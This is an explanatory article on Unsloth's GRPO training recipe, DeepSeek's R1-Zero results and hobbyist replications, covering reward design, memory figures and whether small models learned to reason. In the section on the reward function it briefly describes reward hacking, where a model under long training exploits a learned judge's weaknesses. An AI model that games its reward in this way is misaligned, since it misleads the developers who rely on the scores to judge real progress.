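# Unsloth's GRPO recipe and the hobbyist replications of DeepSeek-R1

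## DeepSeek's R1-Zero result and the training method behind it

Unsloth's GRPO recipe trains a small language model, on a single consumer graphics card, to write out its reasoning before it answers. Unsloth, a company that makes software for training language models with less memory, published the recipe on 6 February 2025 as a blog post with free notebooks. The post offered readers "your own R1", a reference to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released seventeen days earlier. Between the two releases, several small teams and individual programmers had published low-cost imitations of DeepSeek's training, and some of them said they had seen the same "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported. People disagree about whether the small models in these projects learned to reason or whether training mostly brought out what they could already do. Much of the disagreement depends on what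 DeepSeek did and what its training algorithm can reward.

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, which turns it into an instruct model. A reasoning model has had different training, which leads it to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. DeepSeek wanted to know whether a base model could become a reasoning model without being shown examples of reasoning.

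### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek's test model, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training it by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The company deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy, so that it could watch what developed.

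The score came from a reward function with two parts. An accuracy reward checked the final answer, by comparing it with a reference solution in maths or by running test cases in programming. A format reward checked that the reasoning sat inside its tags. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the judge, because a model under long training tends to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a failure known as reward hacking. The method therefore works only where a program can check the answer, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems.

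On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a revised account published in Nature in September 2025, gives the final figure as 77.9%. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and its most common answer is scored.

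Answers also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues attributed this growth to "intrinsic adaptation" with no outside modification, but one of the more striking increases followed a change they made to the training setup. They capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of 10,400 steps, then doubled the cap, and both accuracy and length jumped at that step.

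The "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x* for *a* > 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. It then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again from the original equation with the same first step. DeepSeek's printed excerpt ends there, so it does not show whether the second attempt went any better.

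DeepSeek used "aha moment" differently in the two versions of its paper. In January, it described a model that had learned to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. In Nature, Guo and colleagues tied the moment to a sudden increase in the word "wait". A longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that "wait" hardly occurred early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. A wider list of ten words, including "mistake", "check", "but" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. These counts only measure vocabulary, and "wait" spiked close to when the length cap was doubled. The model may have begun to re-examine its work more often, or the increase may be partly due to the extra room to write.

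R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It first trained V3-Base on thousands of readable reasoning examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more training on examples. The small projects that followed took R1's name but tried to copy R1-Zero.

### How GRPO works

The algorithm in both cases was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a simplified form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO compares each answer's score with an expected score from a value model, a separate network that reads a partly written answer and predicts its final score. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained. Because it is also trained, the hardware must hold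 its weights, gradients and running statistics, which roughly doubles the memory needed for trained networks.

The value model is also hard to train well. The score usually comes only at the last token, and if an answer changes course halfway, its early part is little help in predicting that score. GRPO drops the value model. Instead, the language model answers the same question several times, and the average score of those answers serves as the baseline. This saves memory but requires generating more text. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1-Zero.

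DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it uses fewer computing resources. On a set of maths problems, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly as well once DeepSeek tuned that setting.

One round of GRPO begins with a question *q*. The current model writes a group of *G* answers, *o*₁ to *o*_G, and the reward function gives each a score *r*ᵢ. The program then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

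$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Next, the training software adjusts the model's weights to increase this quantity, averaged over many questions:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

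Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer *o*ᵢ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training increases the total by raising ρᵢ for answers with a positive advantage, which makes them more likely, and lowering it for answers with a negative advantage.

The remaining terms limit the update. Clipping removes the incentive to keep changing an answer's probability once it has moved far enough. With ε at 0.2, for example, the model gains nothing more by raising an above-average answer's probability, or lowering a below-average answer's, beyond 20%. The effect of clipping depends on how many updates the model makes from each set of answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the later batches the model differed from the version that generated them. The version of the free TRL library described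 in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* makes only one update per set of answers, so the ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

The last term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Many later projects omit the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Liu, Chen and colleagues explain why that can be safe in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The penalty was originally meant to keep a model close to text on which a learned reward model was accurate, but a rule that compares an answer with the solution stays accurate however far the model drifts. Omitting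 the penalty also saves memory, because no reference copy is needed.

### A worked example, and groups that teach nothing

Suppose the model writes six answers to one question, two correct (reward 1) and four wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.33. Each correct answer lies 0.67 above it and each wrong answer 0.33 below. The sample standard deviation is 0.52, so the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.29 and the wrong ones about −0.65. (Dividing by six instead of five inside the standard deviation would give +1.41 and −0.71.) The same arithmetic for every possible result looks like this:

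| Correct answers out of six | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | +2.04 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.52 | +1.29 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.91 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.52 | +0.65 | −1.29 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 | +0.41 | −2.04 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | – |

A correct answer is reinforced most strongly when it is rare in its group. When all six scores are equal, each equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator, as in *AgentMath*. The advantage is then zero, and the group doesn't make any answer more or less likely. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

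For GRPO to teach a base model anything, the model has to be a decent guesser already. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that if every guess is wrong, there is "no learning signal whatsoever". Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Guide* is more optimistic, saying "Patience is All You Need" because enough attempts will produce the right answer as long as it has some chance of appearing. Both are true, but a hobbyist with one card and eight attempts per question may not be able to make enough attempts.

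If the reward function also scores format, six wrong answers can still get different total scores, and the model will then learn better formatting from a question it cannot solve.

DeepSeek's starting model, V3-Base, was certainly already decent at guessing answers. The company acknowledged that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including a significant amount of written-out reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. "Without worked examples" therefore fairly describes R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, but not the pretraining that preceded it.

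GRPO also gives every token in a correct answer the same advantage, including the tokens of a dead end or a pointless second check. Kambhampati therefore thinks it strange to conclude that the model has learned anything about the process of solving a problem. The objection seems right for a single answer. Over thousands of answers, however, a habit that helps will appear more often in the correct ones, so training will reinforce it on balance. Training will also reinforce habits that merely accompany success.

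Liu and colleagues also found a problem in the GRPO formula. The *DeepSeekMath* version adds up a value for each token in an answer and divides the total by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 200, and the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Part of the growth in answer length can then be an artefact of the formula rather than a sign of deeper reasoning. The formula printed in the R1 paper does not divide by length, so it is less clear how far this applies to R1-Zero itself. Liu and colleagues also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions, and Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* now lists an option to switch off the scaling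 by standard deviation.

### From R1 to the small replications

Two techniques made this method practical on small machines. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, so only those matrices need gradients. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights in 4-bit precision to save memory. Unsloth made GRPO run with both.

Both differ from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on answers written by a stronger one. GRPO works without a stronger model, as long as developers have questions, a way to check the answers and a model that sometimes gets them right.

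The releases came quickly, all in early 2025:

- 20 January: DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, with six smaller models distilled from it.
- 24 January: Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, offered a minimal reproduction of R1-Zero that trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number from a few given numbers.
- 25 January: The programmer Will Brown shared a short script for GRPO training on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths word problems. Unsloth later used Brown's reward functions in its own examples.
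- 31 January: Schmid (2025), in *Mini-R1*, published a tutorial that applied GRPO to Countdown, starting from an instruct model with 3 billion parameters.
- 6 February: Unsloth published its post and notebooks for a single graphics card.
- 7 February: Researchers at Sea AI Lab and their colleagues published a sceptical study. They argued that there may be no "aha moment" in such replications, because the base models already wrote phrases of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning.

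## The claim that one consumer graphics card is enough

Unsloth (2025) said in its post of 6 February that 7GB of VRAM, the memory on a graphics card, was enough to train the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It said 15GB was enough for any model up to 15 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. By its estimate, this was 80% less VRAM than the standard setup needed, which was Hugging Face's libraries with Flash Attention 2, a memory-saving way of computing part of the model. Two weeks later, Unsloth's *Long-context GRPO* (2025) lowered the minimum to 5GB. Many gaming cards have 8GB or more, and Google's Colab service offers free use of a 16GB card.

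In the February post, Unsloth also told readers to wait at least 300 steps for the reward to rise and to train for at least 12 hours for good results. It called the results of its own one-hour Colab example "subpar" and advised against models smaller than 1.5 billion parameters, which may not learn to produce the thinking tags.

### Where the memory goes

*PLoP* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2025) reports that full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, takes about 84GB of memory for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model processing eight texts of 2,048 tokens at a time. The weights take 12GB and the optimiser's running statistics take 24GB. The other 48GB holds activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps to compute gradients.

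LoRA removes nearly all of the optimiser's share of memory. The size of its added matrices depends on their rank, the inner dimension of each pair. In Hayou and colleagues' example, matrices of rank 16 on two types of layer have 10 million parameters, about 0.33% of the model. Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits instead of 16 then cuts their size to a quarter, from about 16GB to 4GB for Llama 3.1 8B. Unsloth's documentation page *Reasoning* gives a rule of thumb of 1GB of VRAM per billion parameters for a 4-bit model and at least four times as much for LoRA on 16-bit weights.

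Unsloth uses vLLM, a free program built for fast generation, to generate answers. vLLM would normally load its own copy of the model, but in Unsloth's version the two programs share one copy, which Unsloth said saves about 5GB of memory for Llama 3.1 8B.

LoRA saves much less of the memory used by activations, which grows with the length and number of the answers. Unsloth's software moves activations to the computer's RAM and back to the graphics card when they are needed. According to Unsloth, this slows training by 1%.

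The last memory saving is in computing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. At each position in an answer, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which has 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1. The loss only needs the probability of the token that the model actually wrote, but a simple program stores the logits for every position before working it out. Unsloth computes the logits in pieces, keeps the probabilities it needs and discards the rest.

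### The 20 February figures

Unsloth illustrated these savings with Llama 3.1 8B, eight answers per question and a context length (the prompt and answer together) of 20K tokens:

| Memory used for | Standard setup | Unsloth |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including activations | 414GB | 42GB |
| Logits for the GRPO loss | 78.3GB | 9.8GB |
| Second copy of the model for generation | 16GB | 0GB |
| Generation cache | 2.5GB | 2.5GB |
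| Total | 510.8GB | 54.3GB |

The model's dimensions explain most of the smaller entries. A second copy of 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16GB. For the loss, the standard program stores two grids of logits, one from the model in training and one from the reference copy, also at two bytes per number:

$$2 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{answers} \times 20{,}480\ \text{tokens} \times 128{,}256 \approx 78.3\ \text{GB}$$

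(The arithmetic is correct if 20K means 20,480 and a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes.) Processing one answer at a time divides this memory by eight, to 9.8GB.

The generation cache saves vLLM from reprocessing the whole answer each time it adds a token. In each of the model's 32 layers, it holds two lists of 1,024 numbers per token:

$$2 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \times 32\ \text{layers} \times 20{,}480\ \text{tokens} \times 1{,}024 = 2.5\ \text{GB}$$

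Unsloth's advertised memory saving of 90% counts the cache for only one answer, which is 2.5GB. Unsloth acknowledged that it would normally generate all eight answers at once, which takes 20GB. Adding the missing 17.5GB to both totals gives 71.8GB with Unsloth and 528.3GB without it, a saving of 86%.

The training row accounts for 372GB of the saving, over four-fifths of the total, and Unsloth gave no derivation for it. Unsloth reprints the table in its documentation but elsewhere there gives the saving from moving activations as 52GB. That is about an eighth of the 414GB listed for a standard setup, so it may be the figure for one answer. The 414GB is also based on processing all eight answers together, and a standard setup that processed them one at a time would need much less.

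Even 54.3GB is too much for a consumer card, since Nvidia's largest gaming card in February 2025 had 32GB. The table is good evidence that Unsloth's software saves memory, but a reader with a 7GB card is limited to much shorter answers.

### What the notebook trains

Unsloth (2025) published a version of the training code in its release notes that month. The code loads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 4-bit form, adds rank-32 LoRA matrices and trains them on GSM8K. At each step the model generates six answers to one question, of at most 200 tokens each. The run ends after 250 steps, but Unsloth told readers to expect the reward to rise at step 300. By the end of the run, the model has been trained on about 3% of the questions and has generated 1,500 answers, compared with about 5.3 million during R1-Zero's training.

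The 200-token cap makes the run quick but rules out the growth in answer length, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, that DeepSeek reported. Unsloth gave a generation speed of about 300 tokens a second on Colab's free card. At that speed, six answers of 200 tokens take four seconds, while six answers of 4,000 tokens would take 80 seconds. Generation alone would then take almost seven hours over 300 steps, so time is as much of a problem as memory for long reasoning on a small card.

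The code scores each answer with five reward functions by Brown (2025), in *GRPO Llama-1B*, the script he had shared in January:

| Reward function | Maximum | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | The text in the answer tags is identical to the reference answer |
| Integer | 0.5 | The text in the answer tags is all digits |
| Strict format | 0.5 | Tags and line breaks exactly as in the instructions |
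| Soft format | 0.5 | Tags in the right order, with looser spacing |
| Tag count | 0.5 | 0.125 for each of four tags, minus 0.001 per character after the last |

The maximum reward is 4.0 in theory, and half of it is for correctness, but the model still tends to learn the format first.

A response can hardly earn the correctness reward without the answer tags. The program compares the text after the opening answer tag with the reference. If there is no tag, it compares the whole response, so a model that solves the problem in ordinary prose scores zero. Some of the early rise in the correctness reward can therefore come from the model learning to put the answer after the tag on problems it could already solve.

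The other reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose all six answers are wrong, but one earns 0.5 for its tags and the rest earn nothing. The mean is 0.083 and the sample standard deviation is 0.204, so the tagged answer's advantage is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.083}{0.204} \approx +2.04$$

which is the same as for a single correct answer in six, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. The larger reward for correctness only counts for more when the answers in a group differ in both correctness and format. An instruct model that has never seen these tags will often produce groups that differ only in format. Once all six answers use the tags properly, the format rewards cancel out and correctness is what separates them.

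### Faults in the reward functions

The two format functions use text patterns in which a full stop matches any character except a line break, so neither accepts reasoning that runs over several lines. The strict pattern also requires a line break just after the opening tag, where the soft pattern forbids one. No answer can satisfy both, so the highest possible score is 3.5, for a correct answer with its reasoning on a single line. The same reasoning spread over several lines gets at most 3.0. Brown fixed the problem after a reader pointed it out in the comments under his script.

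The tag counter has a less obvious fault. It finds surplus text at the end by splitting the answer at the closing tag followed by a line break. If the answer ends at the tag without a line break, there is nowhere to split, and the program counts the whole answer as surplus. A well-formed answer of 600 characters then loses about 0.6. This penalizes longer answers until the model learns to finish with a line break.

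A minor problem is that Unsloth's code compares answers as text, so if the reference answer is "1,000", a model that writes "1000" gets no correctness reward. Brown's current script removes commas and dollar signs from the reference answers.

The method can still work, but a total reward that mixes so many things is a poor measure of whether the model is getting better at maths.

### The before-and-after test

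AMD's *Train your own R1 reasoning model with Unsloth* is a copy of the notebook adapted for the company's data-centre cards. It ends with a demonstration in which the user gives the request "Calculate pi." first to the untrained model and then to the trained one. Only the second prompt includes the system prompt, with instructions to put the reasoning in tags. If tagged reasoning appears only in the second output, those instructions alone could be the cause.

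AMD concluded that "the reasoning model is much better". The demonstration can't support that. A fair test would give both versions the same prompt and a set of questions with checkable answers. Unsloth's *Tutorial* still tells readers that the first run has no reasoning and that they must load the trained LoRA to reveal it. Hugging Face's *Practical Exercise*, a course version of the notebook, drops the "before" test and makes the more careful claim that the model now "follows the specified format".

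In the February post's example, Phi-4 produced the thinking tag and a correct answer after 100 steps of training. Without training, it did not produce the tag. Unsloth called the results "already clear", but the example covered only one question.

AMD's copy also includes a log of the first three training steps. The average answer is 200 tokens long in the first two steps and 182.5 in the third. AMD's settings allow 768 tokens, so the log probably comes from an earlier run with the 200-token cap. If so, an average of exactly 200 means that all six answers reached the cap. In the first step the average reward is 0.125 with a standard deviation of zero, so the model learned nothing from that step. Six unfinished answers would get this result if each had opened its reasoning tag correctly.

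### Comparisons with earlier projects

About a week before Unsloth's announcement, Schmid had published Mini-R1 with a notebook that ran GRPO with QLoRA through Hugging Face's TRL library. Unsloth was therefore not quite right to say that GRPO had previously worked only with full fine-tuning, and that it had made the method work with LoRA and QLoRA. On a single Nvidia L4, a 24GB data-centre card, Schmid's notebook took more than 20 minutes per step with only two answers per question, so 300 steps would take over four days. Schmid called this "not feasible" and moved the real run to four H100s, much larger data-centre cards, where a step with eight answers took 45 to 60 seconds and the full 450 steps took about six hours.

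Brown's script also has LoRA settings, but he left them off, with a comment that LoRA was not working for him on multiple cards. So LoRA support existed before Unsloth's release, but few people could have made much use of it. Unsloth made it fast enough to be practical, largely by combining it with vLLM. The speed gap is partly due to answer length, since Mini-R1 allowed 1,024 tokens per answer and Unsloth's example allowed 200.

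Unsloth also compared its recipe with TinyZero. It said that TinyZero had needed two A100 cards, with 160GB between them, to get its "aha" moment from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that a single 7GB card could now do the same. But Pan and colleagues write in their instructions for TinyZero that one card is enough for models up to 1.5 billion parameters, and that the two-card setup is for models of 3 billion or more. Their script also trains a value model, which uses memory and which GRPO does not need.

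Unsloth later changed the size of TinyZero's model in its documentation to 3 billion parameters, which matches the two-card setup. It kept the rest of the claim but changed the single card to one with 5GB. The same page gives 5GB as the minimum for models of 1.5 billion parameters or less, so the claim compares the memory used for a larger model with the memory needed for a smaller one.

A 7GB card is still much cheaper than even one A100. But fitting a model into memory doesn't guarantee the same behaviour after training, and Unsloth published no measurements of self-reflection to show that it had reproduced TinyZero's result.

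### Whether LoRA costs performance

The best evidence suggests that, in reinforcement learning, a model can learn as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. It tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each update, with both methods. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. A larger test, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and answers of up to 8,192 tokens, gave almost identical learning curves for the two methods. Both models also began to backtrack and check their work.

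Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because reinforcement learning conveys so little information. If each answer yields roughly one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 answers each yield 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. By the same count, R1-Zero's whole run would yield 5.3 million bits, and the company predicts that LoRA could replicate it. The one-bit figure is a rough estimate, but Unsloth's example uses only 1,500 answers to train matrices of rank 32, so the imprecision hardly matters.

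The match depends on the right settings. LoRA did worse when Thinking Machines Lab added it only to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. In *PLoP*, Hayou and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about which layers to choose, and they report that choosing by a measurement on the model and task matches or beats the usual choices, including in reinforcement learning for maths. AMD's copy of the notebook adds LoRA to all the main layer types, which Thinking Machines Lab's results favour.

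The learning rate is more doubtful. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Unsloth's code uses 0.000005, the same rate as Brown's script, where LoRA is switched off. If that rate was about right for full fine-tuning, it was too low for LoRA, which may be one reason Unsloth's users wait so long for the reward to increase.

Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits is a separate compromise. Unsloth reported that keeping some layers at 16 bits can "dramatically improve accuracy", which implies that plain 4-bit storage can reduce accuracy.

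*Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) reports a more discouraging result. It trained five models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 24 hours on one 48GB card, at a rental cost of about $7.20. It compared LoRA ranks of 8, 64 and 256, with eight answers per question and up to 3,584 tokens per answer. Rank 8 consistently produced little improvement. Rank 256 helped ordinary instruct models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, but damaged two models already heavily trained in maths or reasoning.

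DeepScaleR, a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, clearly improved the most on competition problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. The two ordinary instruct models showed no gain on any of the three competition sets. Their scores before and after training differ by at most 0.1 percentage points on all nine measures, which is suspiciously close for models whose answers had changed in length. The final evaluation may not have used the trained weights.

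The failure at rank 8 may not contradict Thinking Machines Lab's success at rank 1. Khan and colleagues could not compare their results with full fine-tuning, which would not fit on their card. Their runs were also short, sometimes fewer than 300 steps, and the higher-rank models moved further from their starting points in that time. A low-rank model might have caught up with more steps or a higher learning rate. A higher rank may still be the better choice for someone with one card and one day.

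### Unsloth's tools in late 2026

Unsloth has since dealt with several of the early recipe's limits. Its current tutorial links to notebooks for newer models, including Qwen3.5 4B, which also accepts images, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The tutorial says Colab's free 16GB cards can train any model up to 16 billion parameters. Users can switch to Dr. GRPO and other variants of the loss, or leave out answers that hit the length cap. The tutorial still recommends at least 300 steps, which it says may take 30 minutes, and still shows the original reasoning format. It directs readers whose models fail to learn to the "advanced" notebooks, which have a better reward function. The advanced Qwen3 notebook begins with a short round of ordinary fine-tuning "to skip GRPO format learning", as Unsloth's *Gemma 3n now available* release notes put it.

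The biggest change is in how long answers can be. Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning GRPO with 7x Longer Context*, from early 2026, describes software that splits the logits along the length of each answer as well as between answers. On a 24GB card, which some gamers own, it reports a context of 20K tokens for gpt-oss and 32K for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In February 2025, Unsloth said an 8-billion-parameter model needed 54.3GB of memory at 20K tokens. Generating the answers is still the slowest part of training.

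## Whether the small models learned to reason

The best evidence that small models learned to reason is that, after training, they often solved puzzles they had seldom solved before. But the untrained models already wrote the same kind of reasoning, though less usefully, which is the best evidence against it.

### Evidence that they learned

In TinyZero, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on Countdown for under $30. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, failed to learn and only guessed an equation before stopping. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to try combinations, check the results and revise them. Countdown suits a test of reasoning because its numbers are random, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

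Pan claimed only that the team had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described this as a replication of R1 and of DeepSeek's chatbot. It also included Pan's caveat that testing the model on general reasoning would take far more computing power and cost much more than $30.

Schmid reported that the Mini-R1 model had learned the required format by about step 50. It solved about 25% of puzzles at step 100, 40% at step 200 and 50% at step 450. At first it reasoned in full sentences, but from about step 200 it listed combinations and marked each one as too low or correct. In one example, it had to make 78 from 39, 16 and 55. It first tried 55 + 39 − 16, which is correct, but miscalculated and rejected the result as too low. Two lines later it tried 55 − 16 + 39, the same sum in a different order, and got 78.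 The model was still bad at arithmetic, but it had learned to search in a way that could make up for its mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) reports that $42 of training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 competition maths questions, from 63% to 80%. But DeepSeek had already trained this model on answers written by R1, so it could reason at length before Dang and Ngo began. After 150 to 200 training steps, its accuracy fell and it began to mix languages.

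The gain is also uncertain, because it amounts to only seven questions and Dang and Ngo took the result from near the peak of the training curve. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model improved only from 83% to 85%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that changing only the random seed can shift AMC23 scores by up to 13 percentage points. When they tested Dang and Ngo's models repeatedly, the improvements did not hold up.

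### What the models could do before training

*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the sceptical study from Sea AI Lab, looked for self-reflection in models that had received no reinforcement learning. It tested base models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families on 500 questions from the MATH dataset. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperature settings, which control how random the output is, for a total of 40,000 answers per model.

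They then searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". They left out "wait", which DeepSeek had counted, because it does not necessarily signal self-reflection. Every model family except Llama used such phrases before any training. Qwen2.5 models, the usual choice for replications, used them most.

Much of this self-reflection did not help. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used the phrases more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The 7-billion-parameter version sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and sometimes repeated itself without reaching a correct answer. A model can therefore write "let's try again" without reasoning any better. The higher count in wrong answers does not prove that rechecking does harm, since a model may recheck more often on questions it is more likely to get wrong.

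The problem persists after training. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters and often saw it reach the right answer, recheck it and replace it with a wrong one. The team calls this an "Oops Moment".

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from, also wrote self-reflections. In their March follow-up, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH questions and got answers containing "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

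### Why answers got longer

Many people replicating R1 reported that answers first got shorter and then much longer, and they took the increase as an aha moment. In the February study, Liu and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown with GRPO. An answer earned 1 if correct, 0.1 if wrong but properly formatted, and 0 if the program could not parse it.

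Until step 88, the model improved mainly by earning the 0.1 reward more often. Long, rambling answers tended to run out of tokens before reaching the answer tags, so training made them rarer and the average length fell. From step 88, the model began to earn the full reward more often by making more attempts within each answer. These attempts, along with more pointless rechecks, made the answers longer. The apparent sudden insight was therefore partly a change in which reward was easiest to increase.

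But this run is also evidence of learning. Liu and colleagues concluded that training had turned superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection and so improved the model's reasoning. They objected to the idea that training had created self-reflection from nothing.

The length bias in GRPO's formula also contributes to the growth in answer length. In their March experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that answers kept getting longer under standard GRPO even as the reward levelled off. Removing the bias made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about the same. They found the same bias in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the one in verl, the library TinyZero is built on. Longer answers are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning in TinyZero too.

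### How much of the gain is better formatting

Some of the reported improvement in accuracy only makes up for an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five maths benchmarks when given only the question, but 7.9% with R1-Zero's prompt. Training brought the model to about 40% with either prompt. The gain can therefore appear to be about 7 points or 32, depending on the prompt used to test the untrained model.

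Comments under Brown's script suggest that hobbyists saw something similar. One user trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to about 51% on GSM8K and compared this with a published 41.6% for the base model. Another pointed out that the instruct model's published score was 49.6%. If the first user had started from the instruct model, the gain was only about 1.4 points, which could easily be chance on a test of about 1,300 questions.

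The second user had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model and got 73.24%, almost exactly its published score. The model had struggled to follow the required format before training and followed it almost perfectly afterwards. These reports are informal and have no controlled comparison, but their results are what one would expect if the reward functions mainly taught formatting.

Researchers have made similar mistakes. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most understated how well their starting models performed. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the properly tested starting model.

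### Why Qwen improves more than Llama

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used TinyZero's code to train two 3-billion-parameter base models identically on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen2.5 solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack from failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

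To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when the example solutions were all wrong but showed these habits. As a control, they used placeholder text of the same length, and Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%.

This is the most informative experiment on the question, and it supports part of each side's case. Llama had to get the habits from somewhere else first, because reinforcement learning did not produce them. But wrong solutions could not have taught Llama the answers, so reinforcement learning must have taught it to use the habits well enough to double its score.

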